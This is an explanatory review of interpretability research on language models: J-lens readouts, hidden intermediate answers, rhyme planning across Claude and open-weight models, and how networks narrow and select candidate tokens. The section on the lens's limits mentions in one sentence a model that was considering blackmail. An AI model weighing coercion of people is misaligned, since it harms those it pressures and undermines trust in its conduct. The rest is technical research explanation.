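If a request for a sport brings many sports into the J-space, they could be a set of options or simply the idea of sport. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) consider this problem in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Dehaene and Naccache are neuroscientists who helped develop the theory that inspired the J-space research. According to that theory, the brain makes a small amount of selected information available to many of its processes at once. They and their colleagues note that 25 active concepts would be far more than the three or four items that human working memory is usually estimated to hold. They suspect that many of the 25 are redundant, and that the contents are better understood as a single "state of mind" than as dozens of separate items.

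The word lists support that reading. Having been shown only a few animals doesn't explain why a model would represent 80 of them separately, and their disappearing together suggests that they depend on one shared representation. Similarly, finding tennis, rugby and basketball next to soccer might show only that the model has encoded that the answer must be a sport.

The rank correlation suggests that the readout reflects more than the idea of sport. That idea alone would not explain why the order of the sports in the readout follows their order in the final scores, unless both orders simply reflect which sports are most typical. Perhaps the network represents the category, and its members differ in strength within it. Activating the category would then generate the candidates, and the differences in strength would start the selection among them.

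The members work as separate options if each can change without the others. A researcher could test this by removing only the tennis direction from a middle layer and measuring the probabilities of all the sports. If only tennis became less likely, it would have its own representation and meet the third condition for a candidate. If rugby and basketball also became less likely, the removal would have weakened a representation that the three sports share. The swaps come close to this test, but each one changes two items and brings in an item from outside the leading group.

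Numbers raise the same problem. When the model had to silently count the characters in a 40-character line, the J-lens listed "forty" along with 39, 41, 43, "fifty" and "thirty". These could be rival counts or one imprecise estimate. Some of the nearby numbers probably come from the method itself. When Gurnee and colleagues traced how the model computed (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, they found 26 and 29 among the tokens near the intermediate result 21. They warn that while a concept is still forming, the method can pick up a closely related one. The presence of 26 therefore doesn't show that the model considered and rejected it.

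The number of options named in a prompt does not reliably indicate how many are represented in the model's activations. When a prompt named two strategies, repeating a choice or switching, only the one the model went on to follow was strongly present at the end of the prompt. The other may have been strongly present earlier, before the readout, or it may never have been a serious option.

In the same collection of commentaries, Patrick Butlin and colleagues, who study whether AI could be conscious, suggest that models might use the J-space to deliberate about options and assess them against their goals. The experiments on naming an item don't show this, because a network could rank ten sports by how strongly the request activates each one, without comparing any two of them or evaluating which is better.

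### Hidden answers on the way to the answer

To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model has to identify the animal before it can give the number, which makes this a *two-hop* question. "Spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the J-lens lists it in the middle layers. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced the model's internal representation of "spider" with that of "ant", its answer changed from 8 to 6.

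They repeated this with 50 two-hop questions and counted a swap as successful only if the matching answer became the model's most likely output, a stricter standard than reaching the top five. The swap worked for 54% of the questions in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The same method works on a rhyme word the model has planned for the end of a line of verse.

Swapping the animals took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the numbers, which suggests that the model first works out the animal and then uses it to find the number of legs. Alternatively, the J-lens vector for "spider" may also contain some of the vector for "8", so that swapping the animals changes the answer directly, but then both swaps should take effect at the same depth.

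The researchers also tested whether the hidden answer affects the final answer through the J-space. For each of 90 questions, they built a representation of the hidden answer by averaging activations over prompts that implied it in different ways. Swapping only the J-space part, which made up roughly 10% to 15% of the variation, changed the final answer in 61% of cases. Swapping the remainder changed it in 28% of cases, and in only 6% when the researchers kept the J-space from changing in response. These hidden answers therefore affect the final answer mainly through the J-space, although the remainder has more influence here than when the model names an item.

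One swap can also affect the answers to many questions. Replacing France with China changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. The new answer ranked first in 76 of 192 trials with countries, months, animals and numbers. Success ranged from 42 of 48 trials for countries to none of 48 for numbers. Swaps usually failed when the J-lens had barely detected the original word. Doubling the strength of the swap raised the total from 76 to 101.

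The arithmetic example shows why the role of a represented word matters. In (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the intermediate results are 21 and 42. Replacing 42 with 63 made the model favour 70 (63 + 7), while replacing 21 with 63 made it favour 133 (63 × 2 + 7). The researchers put the same number into the activations both times, but the network treated it as the result of a different step each time. Neither 21 nor 42 was a candidate for the final answer, although the J-lens lists them just as it lists 49. Similarly, a readout that contains "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't reveal which of the three is a possible answer.

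Before the J-lens existed, as Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge, Li and colleagues had read hidden intermediate answers to two-hop questions from middle layers with the logit lens and changed the final answer by editing them. All of these edits replace one hidden answer with another, so they don't show whether a network can work with several at once. Shalev, Feder and Goldstein reported in *Distributional Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) that middle layers represent a set of possible intermediate answers, and that a corresponding set of final answers is active in the output. For instance, if the middle layers represented both spider and ant as possible animals in a question about number of legs, both 8 and 6 would gain probability.

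Shalev and colleagues described the step from the first set to the second as a simple linear transformation, and interpreted the match between the sets as a sign of parallel reasoning paths. The sets matched even when the model lacked the knowledge to answer correctly. This suggests that the network can keep several candidates active without knowing the facts, but the sets could also match because the model associates one category with the other. Researchers can test a single path by swapping in a different animal and checking the number of legs. To establish parallel paths, they would have to do this for each animal separately while leaving the others in place.

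### What the lens can miss

A J-lens vector corresponds to a single token, so an answer such as "ice hockey" has no vector of its own. When a model was considering blackmail, the J-lens listed "black", and when the hidden answer was "photosynthesis", the closest entry was "phot". J-lens candidate lists therefore omit answers longer than one token or show only fragments of them.

Gurnee and colleagues tried to overcome this with a *template lens*. They had Claude write short passages that each stopped just before a particular word would naturally follow, and they averaged the model's activations at the ends of those passages. They did this for about 12,700 words and adjusted each average to emphasize how it differed from the others. When they swapped the resulting direction for Tchaikovsky with the one for Beethoven, the model's answer about the nationality of *Swan Lake*'s composer changed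 from Russian to German. But researchers must choose the template lens's vocabulary in advance, and in early layers it sometimes lists the final answer where it should list an intermediate step.

The J-lens, like a probe, can also miss information that the network uses. In eleven passages with lines of a regular width, Sonnet 4.5 broke its own lines at about the right place, so it was using the width, but almost no numbers appeared in the readout. Swapping the J-lens directions for the relevant numbers didn't move the line breaks. When the researchers asked for the width of a line, numbers did appear in the readout, and swapping them changed the reply.

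Some readouts make no sense, and the researchers have not measured how often this happens. They also don't know whether the early layers' readouts are noisy because those layers contain no candidates or because the lens can't read them.

All of the J-lens results described here come from one laboratory studying its own models, whose activations outsiders cannot inspect. Anthropic also invited the commentaries. Dehaene and Naccache wrote theirs over several rounds of discussion with the team, which added new analyses partly in response to their questions. Dehaene used Claude Opus 4.8 to help with the first draft. They still argued that the figure of 25 active concepts overstated the capacity of the J-space, and the later word-list analyses supported this criticism.

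Anthropic released the code for the J-lens and the prompts from its experiments, and an online demonstration lets anyone apply the lens to open-weight models, whose parameters are public. Dehaene and colleagues' collection also includes a commentary by Neel Nanda, who leads research on the internals of language models at Google DeepMind and independently replicated some of the findings on an open-weight model. His replication makes it less likely that the J-space is peculiar to Claude. However, the success rates for the swaps come only from Claude models and could be higher or lower in others.

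## Planning a later word in advance

A model can name a sport in one word. Rhyming verse is harder because the model must write the rest of a line before it reaches the word that has to rhyme. Researchers at Anthropic gave their model Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The model might have improvised most of that line and picked a rhyme only at the end, or it might have represented "rabbit" before it wrote "His" and based the words in between on that.

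### Forward and backward planning

*What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) splits planning into two parts. In *forward planning*, the model represents a property of a later word, such as its sound, at an earlier position in the text. In *backward planning*, it uses that representation to generate the words in between. The paper counts planning as successful only if the early representation affects the later word and if the words in between make that word more likely. Planning is *implicit* if the representation exists only in the activations, and *explicit* if the model writes the plan out.

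A network could have "rabbit" ready from the start without building the line toward it. It could then write "His hunger was enormous and he ate", which leaves no place for the word.

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) use the same two parts but require the early representation to cause a specific word or concept more than one token ahead. In their example, "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may represent Austin as soon as it reads "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin". This counts as backward planning only if the representation also caused the model to write "is", which is unlikely because "is" is easy to predict without knowing the capital.

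### Rabbit, habit and green

Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied the carrot couplet in 2025 with a *cross-layer transcoder*, an auxiliary network that breaks activations down into many features, each ideally representing one concept. According to Jacopin (2026) in *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, features for candidate rhyme words were active at the newline between the two lines, before the model began writing the second.

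When the Anthropic team suppressed a feature for words that rhyme with "it", the line ended in "jaguar", according to TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries*. When they suppressed only the "rabbit" feature, the line ended in "habit". The middle of the line also changed. Maar and colleagues quote the new version as "His hunger was a powerful habit", which drops the comparison that had introduced the rabbit. "Like a starving habit" would have made little sense, so this change is evidence of backward planning as well.

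The researchers also injected words unrelated to the rhyme, such as "green". Across 25 poems, the injected word appeared in the model's line 70% of the time. In the experiment that varied where they intervened, the change had an effect only at the newline. But Jacopin notes that the team found features for planned words in only about half of the poems it investigated, so even this model may not always plan its rhymes.

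Gurnee and colleagues later found a similar result with the J-lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. When they replaced "fight" with "light" in the activations, a line that had ended in "coming fight" ended in "morning light". The adjective changed along with the rhyming word, although "coming light" would also have been possible. One example can't show how often this happens.

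Both experiments used Anthropic's closed models, so several groups have looked for the same kind of planning in open-weight models, with much more mixed results.

### Steering the rhyme in 23 open models

Maar and colleagues tested 23 models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. They used steering, which needs no transcoder:

1. They chose ten rhyme families, such as words ending in "-ing", and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 105 first lines for each.
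2. For a pair of families, they averaged a model's activations over 85 lines from each, at the last word of the line or at the newline after it, and took the difference.
3. They added the difference at that one position while the model read a new first line, then let it write the second line as usual.

To push a couplet from "-ick" to "-ain", for example, they added:

steering vector = 1.5 × (average for "-ain" lines − average for "-ick" lines)

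After a first line ending in "a bird's wing", Gemma 2 9B normally wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards an "-ight" rhyme, it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". In most models, steering produced the new rhyme about as often as the model rhymed without steering. Steering was clearly less successful only in the models that were worst at rhyming without it.

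That is evidence of forward planning. To test for backward planning, the researchers took a second line, such as "And stood for years, enduring every trick", and deleted its last word and the whole first line. The model then had to supply a last word with no sign that the text was a poem. If it chose "-ick" words more often than chance, the earlier words in the line must have been leading to that rhyme. Every model produced the original rhyme more often than chance. Lines written under steering led to the new rhyme about as often as ordinary lines led to the original one, so steering had also changed the words before the last one.

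Lines that end in "rain" and "pain" may differ from lines that end in "brick" and "trick" in subject as well as sound, which is a possible confound. A steering vector that also shifted the subject towards bad weather would make "rain" a likely ending without any plan to rhyme. Averaging over 85 lines should reduce this effect but can't rule it out.

The researchers found a similar pattern outside poetry. They wrote questions whose answers were nouns that take different articles, such as "an eye" and "a heart", and steered the models at the end of the question. In all 23 models, steering changed both the noun and the article before it. Here the model has to plan only a word or so ahead, far less than it does for a line of verse.

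### Where the rhyme is stored

Steering at the last word of the first line doesn't establish whether the model plans its rhyme in advance. If the line ends in "fright", the model has to represent "fright" because the word is in the prompt. Changing that representation to "fear" may work like editing the prompt, and the model may still not select a rhyme until the end of the next line. The newline is a better place to look for planning because it has no sound of its own, so any rhyme information there must come from earlier text.

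Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, compared the two positions in models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families. They first trained probes to predict the rhyme word the model would write. In ordinary text, probes predicting the token eight positions ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies. In couplets, where the rhyme was also about eight tokens away, probes at the newline did far better. They also beat probes at the first word of the second line, at least in the largest model of each family. In Gemma-3, this gap grew from 11 percentage points in the smallest model to 38 in the largest.

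The researchers then used activation patching to test whether the models relied on this information. They took two first lines that were identical except for the last word, such as "fright" and "fear", and copied the activation at one position from the second run into the first. If the model then rhymed with "fear", the activation at that position controlled the rhyme. Ma and Rui call such a position a *causally active planning site*. The table gives the share of completions that switched rhyme when the researchers replaced the activations in every layer at once.

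| Model | Patched at the last word | Patched at the newline |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3 70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Only Gemma-3-27B used the rhyme information at the newline. The other models relied on the rhyme word itself, even though probes could also detect the rhyme at the newline in the largest of them. Ma and Rui suggest that the newline may accumulate rhyme information passively by attending to the word just before it, without anything later using that information. Someone relying on the probes alone would have concluded that all three families plan at the newline.

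In Gemma-3-27B, the rhyme information appears to move from the last word to the newline. Patching the last word changes the rhyme in the early layers but stops working around layer 30, where patching the newline starts to work. The success rate for the newline peaks at 63% at layer 33. Ma and Rui traced the transfer to five *attention heads*, the parts of a layer that copy information from one position to another. Replacing only what those five heads carried from the last word to the newline switched the rhyme in 57% of completions, while replacing random heads switched none. These rates come from five pairs of lines, and success rates for individual pairs at layer 33 ranged from 40% to 90%, so the figures could easily change with more data.

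Maar and colleagues also found that steering at the newline had a strong effect in Gemma-3-27B and in Gemma 2 9B, the second of which Ma and Rui did not test. Size alone therefore doesn't explain which models use the newline, since a model with 9 billion parameters does and one with 70 billion does not. In four couplets from Gemma 2 9B, patching two attention heads recovered 59% to 93% of steering's effect on word choice.

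Jacopin tried to reproduce the newline result in two smaller models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. He uses the word *prolepsis* for an early commitment that later layers don't correct. In one test, the prompt stopped just before the last word of a four-line verse, where the natural rhyme was a word like "out". Jacopin suppressed the features for that rhyme and injected "around" at each of the 31 positions in turn. The probability of "around" stayed near 0.000005% at every position except the last, where it rose to 45.7%.

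This looks like the sharp peak in Claude 3.5 Haiku, but in a different place. At the last position, "around" was the next word, so this experiment can't show planning several words ahead. In a correction added in July 2026, Jacopin says that the newline has no causal effect in these two models. The result was also often very weak. In Gemma, the peak fell at the last position for 95 of 136 combinations of prompt and injected rhyme, but the injected word reached a probability of 10% in only nine.

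Jacopin also reported that six simpler methods, including steering, failed to redirect the rhyme in Gemma 2 2B, and first concluded that planning is visible only with transcoders. Maar and colleagues' success with ordinary steering is evidence against that conclusion, and Jacopin's corrected version limits the claim to the six methods he tried.

### Little preparation in Qwen-3

A model can choose a rhyme early without preparing for it. Hanna and Ameisen looked for both the early choice and the preparation in five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They gave the models 985 first lines, and the largest model rhymed about 60% of the time, or 80% if a shared vowel counted as a rhyme.

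The researchers then used transcoders to trace how the models reached the rhyme. Given the line "Fury burns where calm once stayed", the 14-billion-parameter model wrote "Hope flickers where the shadows laid". It showed little sign of a plan when it began the second line. About halfway through, features for being near the end of a line of poetry became active and directed attention back to the end of the first line. This brought features for the "-ayed" sound into the second line, where they stayed active until the model wrote "laid".

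The researchers next suppressed the rhyme features at the end of the first line and boosted those from a different couplet. The two largest models switched to the new rhyme in about 40% of cases, which shows forward planning. To check for backward planning, they removed the last word from both the steered second line and the original, then compared how the model completed each. If the steered line had prepared for the new rhyme, it should have led to that rhyme more often than the original did. But while steering continued, the model gave the new rhyme about equally often after either line. When they turned steering off, the model returned to the original rhyme nearly 60% of the time, even after the steered line.

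Maar and colleagues also tested Qwen3 models and found backward planning in all of them. Their results probably differ from Hanna and Ameisen's because the tests were different. Hanna and Ameisen kept the first line in the text, so the model could look up the rhyme there and needed little help from the words in between. Maar and colleagues removed the first line, so those words were the only clue left, and even a slight bias towards the rhyme would show up. Both results could be right if the wording of the second line is biased towards its rhyme but the model doesn't depend on that bias.

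In a small minority of couplets, Hanna and Ameisen found features for a specific upcoming word. For instance, a feature for "night" was active before the model wrote "in the night". When they used such features to steer the models partway through simple stories, the models sometimes produced a whole phrase that fit, and larger models did so more often. This looks like planning over three or four words, far less than a full line.

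### Several plans at once

The carrot couplet suggests that a network can have two rhymes available at the same time. The feature for "habit" may already have been active at the newline and taken over when the researchers suppressed "rabbit". Alternatively, the feature for the rhyme sound, which was still active, could have activated "habit" after "rabbit" was suppressed. Distinguishing these explanations would require measuring how active "habit" was before the suppression and testing whether changing its activity at that point altered the model's choice.

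Steering towards a rhyme family is even weaker evidence of separate plans. A representation of "-ight" leaves "light", "night" and "fright" possible without representing any of them individually, just as the idea of sport can be active without tennis being represented separately.

Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, looked for alternative plans in a task where they could list every correct answer. They trained small language models to find a path through a network of numbered points, always from point 1 to point 2. Each prompt listed the connections in random order. In the main experiment, there were two correct paths and one decoy, with no intermediate points in common. The model had to write only one path. The researchers wanted to know whether its activations before the answer contained information about the correct path it left out.

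They trained another network to compress all the activations from a prompt into a single code, and did the same for each path. They then measured the *mutual information* between the codes, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other:

I(A; B) = sum over all a and b of p(a, b) × log [p(a, b) / (p(a) × p(b))]

If the codes are unrelated, p(a, b) equals p(a) × p(b), every logarithm is zero, and so is the total. If there are two equally common codes on each side and they always match, the total is 1 bit. The branch-awareness score compares the unused correct path with the decoy, using only problems that the model solved:

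ratio = I(activations; unused correct path) / I(activations; decoy path)

The short paths had four points and the long ones had six, counting the start and the goal. The researchers trained some models to predict the next token, as is usual, and others to predict several tokens at once.

| Paths | Training | Ratio | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | Next token | 7.60 | 92% |
| Short | Several tokens | 6.29 | 88% |
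| Long | Next token | 1.45 | 60% |
| Long | Several tokens | 1.82 | 85% |

The prompt also contains the decoy's connections, so the ratio should be close to 1 if the activations held only a copy of the prompt. All four ratios are higher, so the models must have computed something that distinguished the unused solution from the decoy, although the difference was much smaller for long paths.

A ratio of 7.60 could be high simply because the activations held almost no information about the decoy, so it doesn't mean that a model considered the second solution 7.6 times as seriously. Mutual information is also an average over many problems, so it can't show that both solutions were active together in any one of them. A network might work out which points connect to the goal, which would mark both solutions, without being close to writing the second one. The researchers didn't change the activations.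 If weakening the chosen path in the activations made the model write the other correct path, that would be much better evidence of two competing plans.

### Whether early features only help the next word

Language models learn by predicting the next token, but training on a later word also adjusts the computation at the earlier positions that its prediction draws on. The network can therefore learn to store information that doesn't help predict the next token but will help with a later one, which researchers call *pre-caching*. The *breadcrumbs* hypothesis holds instead that the network computes only what helps predict the next token, and that some of those features happen to be useful later as well. If so, a probe may be able to detect a rhyme at the newline even if the model hasn't planned it.

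Most of the open models may represent "fright" simply because it is in the text, and look it up again when a rhyme is due. This even simpler account seems to explain much of the evidence from couplets, and it fits the patching results for Qwen3-32B and Llama-3 70B well. It fits less well with Maar and colleagues' finding that the words leading up to the rhyme tend to suit it, though the model could be looking up the earlier rhyme word throughout the line as well as at the end.

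The newline in the two Gemma models is harder to explain as breadcrumbs, because the next word is usually something like "and", which hardly depends on the rhyme. In Gemma 2 9B, the two important attention heads attend to the end of the first line from every position in the second, but they significantly affect the prediction at only some positions, usually late in the line. The information goes mostly unused until then, which looks more like pre-caching.

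Ustaomeroglu and colleagues found a similar difference between tasks. When their models continued sentences from an artificial grammar, the activations from the prompt contained the most information about the next token, and only about a fifth as much about the one ten tokens later. On short paths, the activations contained more information about the second intermediate point than about the first, as one would expect if the model worked backwards from the goal. But the second point may just have been easier to determine, and again the researchers made no interventions.

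Hanna and Ameisen tested a version of the deflationary reading. They had Qwen-3 models complete sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model must write "an" before it can write "accountant". Only the 14-billion-parameter model reliably wrote "an" where it should, and the two smallest always wrote "a". Features for "accountant" were active before the model wrote the article. Suppressing them made correct uses of "an" less likely, and boosting them fivefold corrected many errors.

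The researchers also tested whether the "accountant" feature raises the score of "an" directly, since the two words often occur together. They changed the feature again but held all the other features at their original values. The effect became much weaker, and boosting the feature now did harm as often as it helped. Most of the effect must therefore pass through other features, such as the ones that promote "a" or "an".

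Another objection is that the model may treat "an accountant" as one long word, so that writing "an" is just the start of writing "accountant". Hanna and Ameisen reply that the larger models also succeeded with sentences like "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", which continues "is 1", a phrase hardly anyone would think of as a single word. This makes a good case for planning, but only one or two words ahead.

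The experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku is still the strongest evidence against the deflationary reading for a whole line of verse. Looking up the rhyme can't explain a line that ends in "green" when nothing in the poem rhymes with it. But as with the swap from soccer to rugby, the researchers introduced "green" themselves, and Ma and Rui raise a similar concern about their own patches. Suppressing "rabbit" avoids this problem because the network had produced that representation itself. Removing it changed the middle of the line as well as the end.

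Hanna and Ameisen suggest a reason why planning might be rare in the models they studied. During ordinary training, the text supplies the correct next word whatever the model predicted, so a model that fails to predict "an" is still trained to predict "accountant" after the right article. In reinforcement learning, a model continues from its own words, including its mistakes, which may put more pressure on it to plan. They did not test this. The open models in all of these studies have at most 70 billion parameters, and Hanna and Ameisen found that both kinds of planning improved with size, so larger models may well plan further ahead.

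## How the network settles on one candidate

Even if soccer, tennis and rugby are all present in a model's activations, it doesn't follow that anything in the network chooses between them. A simple argument concludes that nothing does:

1. At each position, the network outputs one score for every token, and these scores form a single ranking.
2. A decoding rule outside the network picks a token from that ranking.
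3. Between the input and the final scores, no step evaluates candidates that are already available. Each layer only adjusts the ranking.

If all three premises are true, the network only generates, and the only selection is the draw.

The first premise is true by design, but it describes only the end of the process. A network could compare five sports in its middle layers and still output one score for each. The second premise is also true, but under greedy decoding the network's scores completely determine the choice. The argument therefore depends on the third premise.

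If that premise is right, a network settles on a word by gradually sharpening the probabilities. Suppose "Beijing", "Shanghai" and "Guangzhou" have scores of 3, 2 and 1 halfway through the network. Doubling all three raises Beijing's share of the probability from 67% to 87% and leaves the order unchanged. A separate selection step could instead subtract 5 from Beijing's original score because the model has already named it. Shanghai would then lead with 72%, for a reason unrelated to how good an answer Beijing is.

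### Raising every answer, then lowering some

A model that lists three cities in China has to recall cities and avoid repeating itself. It might recall only cities it hasn't named yet, or it might recall all of them each time and then suppress the ones it has already named. Only the second method eliminates candidates after recalling them.

In *Promote, Suppress, Iterate*, Yan and Jia (2025) found the second pattern in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct. The models used greedy decoding to list cities in a country, songs by an artist or films with an actor. Yan and Jia analyzed only lists with three correct answers, which Llama produced for 122 of 168 countries but about 13% of artists and 15% of actors.

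They applied the unembedding matrix separately to what each layer's attention and MLP added at the position just before an answer. A positive score for "Beijing" means that the component raises Beijing, and a negative score means that it lowers it. When the model is about to write its second city, the sequence runs roughly as follows:

1. In the middle layers, attention copies information about the country to the last position.
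2. From the middle layers onwards, the MLPs raise all three cities, including Beijing, which the model has just written.
3. From about layer 28 of 32, attention lowers Beijing, and the MLPs lower it as well.
4. In the final layers, both raise the answers again, especially those the model has not yet given.

To find out which words in the text mattered, the researchers used activation patching, with noise added to the country or to the earlier answers. For both, restoring the right activations raised the probability of the next answer by around 55 percentage points or more. They then isolated what attention brings from a single word, with a method they call Token Lens:

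contribution of "Beijing" = sum over attention heads of (attention to "Beijing" × what the head copies from it)

When the researchers converted this contribution into token scores, they found that it lowered Beijing's score in the late layers. MLPs can't read earlier positions directly, so the researchers cut the attention from the last position to "Beijing" and measured how the MLPs' scores changed. With the connection in place, the MLPs lowered Beijing's score more and also raised the scores of the cities the model had yet to name. The earlier answer therefore helps the model recall new cities as well as avoid repeating Beijing.

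This is good evidence against the third premise. The MLPs raise Beijing's score even when it can no longer be the next answer, and later layers lower the score because Beijing is already in the list. The two steps therefore use partly different information, though the earlier answers contribute to both.

The evidence is weaker on whether either step can change or fail without the other. The researchers measured how cutting attention changed the MLPs' scores, but this doesn't establish that the model would have repeated Beijing. They also excluded incorrect lists, where separate failures would appear. For example, the model could recall Chinese cities but fail to suppress one it had already listed ("Beijing, Shanghai, Beijing"), or avoid repetition but recall a wrong answer ("Beijing, Shanghai, Tokyo").

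Yan and Jia also looked at whether recall and suppression happen in different attention heads. They counted a head as raising a word if its score for that word was more than one standard deviation above the layer's average, and as lowering it if the score was more than one below. Heads that often raised words also tended to lower words, so Yan and Jia suggest that recall and suppression may not be independent. But a head that raised one of the four tracked words and lowered another counted towards both measures, so heads with large effects of any kind could score highly on both.

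Suppression also doesn't explain most of the choice. It explains why the model doesn't write Beijing twice, but not why it writes Shanghai before Guangzhou, since it had named neither. It also can't explain which sport a model names when it names only one, because there are no earlier answers to suppress.

### Narrowing the field

Removing candidates makes the remaining choice easier. For a token to have 90% of the probability when all its rivals are equally strong, it needs a lead of:

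ln(9 × number of rivals)

That is 2.2 points against one rival and 13.7 against 100,000. *Context-Gated Associative Retrieval* (Choraria, Gerogiannis and colleagues, 2026) proves a more general version of this result. It proposes that the context of a prompt first narrows the set of candidates, and the question then selects from those left.

They tested the idea on Llama-3-8B by having it label film reviews as positive or negative. When the prompt included a few labelled examples, the tokens with substantial probability shrank to little more than the labels in the later layers. Without examples, the probability remained spread over many tokens. The researchers then calculated a score for each token from two parts:

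score = match with the new review + λ × match with the average effect of the examples

The number λ sets how much weight the examples get. The highest-scoring token was correct up to about 86% of the time, compared with about 95% when the model had the examples in its prompt.

The result shows that the examples and the review contribute different information, and that adding the two contributions recovers most of the model's accuracy. But addition gives the same sum in either order, so the formula fits equally well whether the network narrows the candidates before choosing one or does both at once. The only evidence for an order is that the set of tokens shrinks in the later layers. That could also be sharpening, in which the two labels become increasingly likely relative to all other tokens.

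### A candidate set in a sorting network

Very small networks allow closer tests. In *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer networks to sort lists of 16 different whole numbers. After each number, the network had to find the next larger one in the list. The networks learned to do this perfectly, but in different ways. When the researchers switched off the attention in the second layer, some networks still sorted every list and others sorted almost none.

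In the networks that needed only the first attention layer, attention went mainly to the next number but also to somewhat larger ones. On average, about 3.6 numbers each received more than 4% of the attention. After 250, for example, the network might read from 254, 257 and 260. Sometimes the network output the correct number even though another number received more attention. The researchers suggest that attention collects a *candidate set* and that the MLPs and the unembedding matrix then select from it.

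This would be a clear case of generation followed by selection, but the selection step is still a hypothesis. These networks also fail on lists of consecutive numbers, such as 41, 42 and 43 in a random order. When the network writes 43 instead of 42, selection has failed if 42 was in the candidate set, and generation has failed if it was missing. Checking which happens would directly test whether the two steps can fail separately.

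The networks that needed both attention layers work differently, in that the first layer appears to give the second an upper limit for its search. With 250 as the current number, the researchers forced the first layer to attend to various larger numbers. The second layer then usually attended to a number between 250 and the forced one. This number rose as the forced one increased, then levelled off at around 300. When the researchers instead forced the second layer to attend to a particular number, the network wrote that number almost every time. The final choice can therefore change while the limit stays the same, although the researchers supplied the new choice themselves, as in the swap from soccer to rugby.

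Even these networks don't always need the second step. When the next number was only one higher, most of them still found it with the second attention layer switched off.

Which method a network learned depended on its random starting weights. When the starting weights were equally large in both layers, 26 of 100 networks came to need both layers. Making the second layer's starting weights about 30% larger raised that number to 100, and making the first layer's about 20% larger reduced it to zero. Both kinds of network sort ordinary 16-number lists perfectly, so nobody could distinguish them by their answers on those lists.

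### When the winner becomes fixed

If selection is a separate late step, the leading word should not be settled until that step. *Looking Beyond the Top-1* (Lioubashevski, Schlank and colleagues, 2024) used the logit lens to track the ranking of tokens through the layers of GPT2-XL, a language model from 2019. The paper counted a place in the ranking as settled once the same token held it in every later layer. In one example, "toy" settled in first place at layer 44, "ball" in second at layer 45 and "ribbon" in third at layer 46. Across 60,000 tokens of news text, the places tended to settle in this order.

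The researchers concluded that the network performs a series of tasks, first determining the best token, then the next best. A probe could identify the current task from the activations 91% of the time, against 20% by chance. The researchers also took an activation from a position where the top token had settled and inserted it at another position that would have settled on the same token in a much later layer. The token then often settled immediately, whereas activations from before the settling point almost never had this effect. The researchers interpret this as evidence of a switch that moves the network to the next task. But the inserted activation already ranked the winning token first, so the result may only show that later layers tend to keep the top token in place.

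The same order appeared in a GPT2-XL with random weights, but more weakly and only as far as fourth place. A probe identified the task in that network 86% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. An untrained network contains no information about which words are good continuations, so it can't have settled on its first-place word by comparing how well the words fit.

The order in which places settle is probably due partly to how rankings work. When "ball" overtakes "toy" for first place, first and second place both change, so second place can rarely settle before first. This would happen in any network whose ranking changes from layer to layer, whether or not the changes mean anything.

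In a trained network, the second-ranked word seems to be a better alternative when it settles early. When GPT2-XL's top-ranked word was wrong, the second-ranked word was correct 32% of the time if it had settled at least seven layers before the end, and 17% of the time if it settled only in the last layer. Early settling is useful evidence that a candidate is plausible, but it may simply be more common in text that is easier to predict.

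J-lens readouts also switch to the next token in the last few layers, and Gurnee and colleagues say those layers select the output token. But in one of their examples, the model was copying a sentence while concentrating on citrus fruits, and the readout changed from "orange" to "edly", the end of "crookedly". The copied sentence allowed only that ending, so "orange" was never a candidate for the next token.

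An answer can also appear late because the calculation takes several steps. In the arithmetic problem (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, 21 reached the top of Opus 4.5's readout about 71% of the way through the network, 42 followed about eight percentage points later, and the answer, 49, ranked first only in the final layers. The answer came last because it depended on the other two numbers, not because of competition between candidates. Gurnee and colleagues report some competition for a place in the J-space, but they consider it unclear whether this resembles the "ignition" that workspace theory describes in the brain, where one content suddenly becomes dominant.

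### Changing the choice between two given options

In another of their experiments, the prompt supplied the options, so the researchers could try to change only the choice. The model read a history of choices between A and B that ended in A. One version of the prompt said the latest outcome had made the model happy, and the other said it had made the model sad. Both told it to consider whether to repeat its choice or switch, then answer with one letter. It answered A in the happy version and B in the sad one.

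The J-lens listed words such as "repeat" in the first case and "switch" in the second. The researchers swapped the strategy directions between the two prompts' activations. The happy version now produced B, and the sad version produced A.

Both letters were in the prompt throughout, and the researchers changed a representation of a strategy rather than of either letter. This intervention comes closer to changing only which candidate the model selects than the swap from soccer to rugby, which inserted the new answer directly.

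However, the model may not have compared A with B. It could have gone from "sad" to "switch" and from "switch" to B, just as it goes from a web to a spider and from a spider to eight legs. B would then become available only after the model had settled on switching, and the model would again be generating and selecting its answer in one step. Measuring how strongly the model represents each letter before and after the swap would help distinguish these explanations. The result also comes from a single pair of prompts, so it is weak evidence of how reliably such a swap works.

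### Whether late layers compare the options

Multiple-choice questions also put every option in the prompt. Eliasof (2026), in *How Language Models Compress and Compare*, studied how 14 open-weight models represent such questions from layer to layer. For each layer, he built a *token covariance map*, which measures how similarly the activations at any two positions in the prompt vary:

covariance of positions i and j = average of (activation i − mean) × (activation j − mean)

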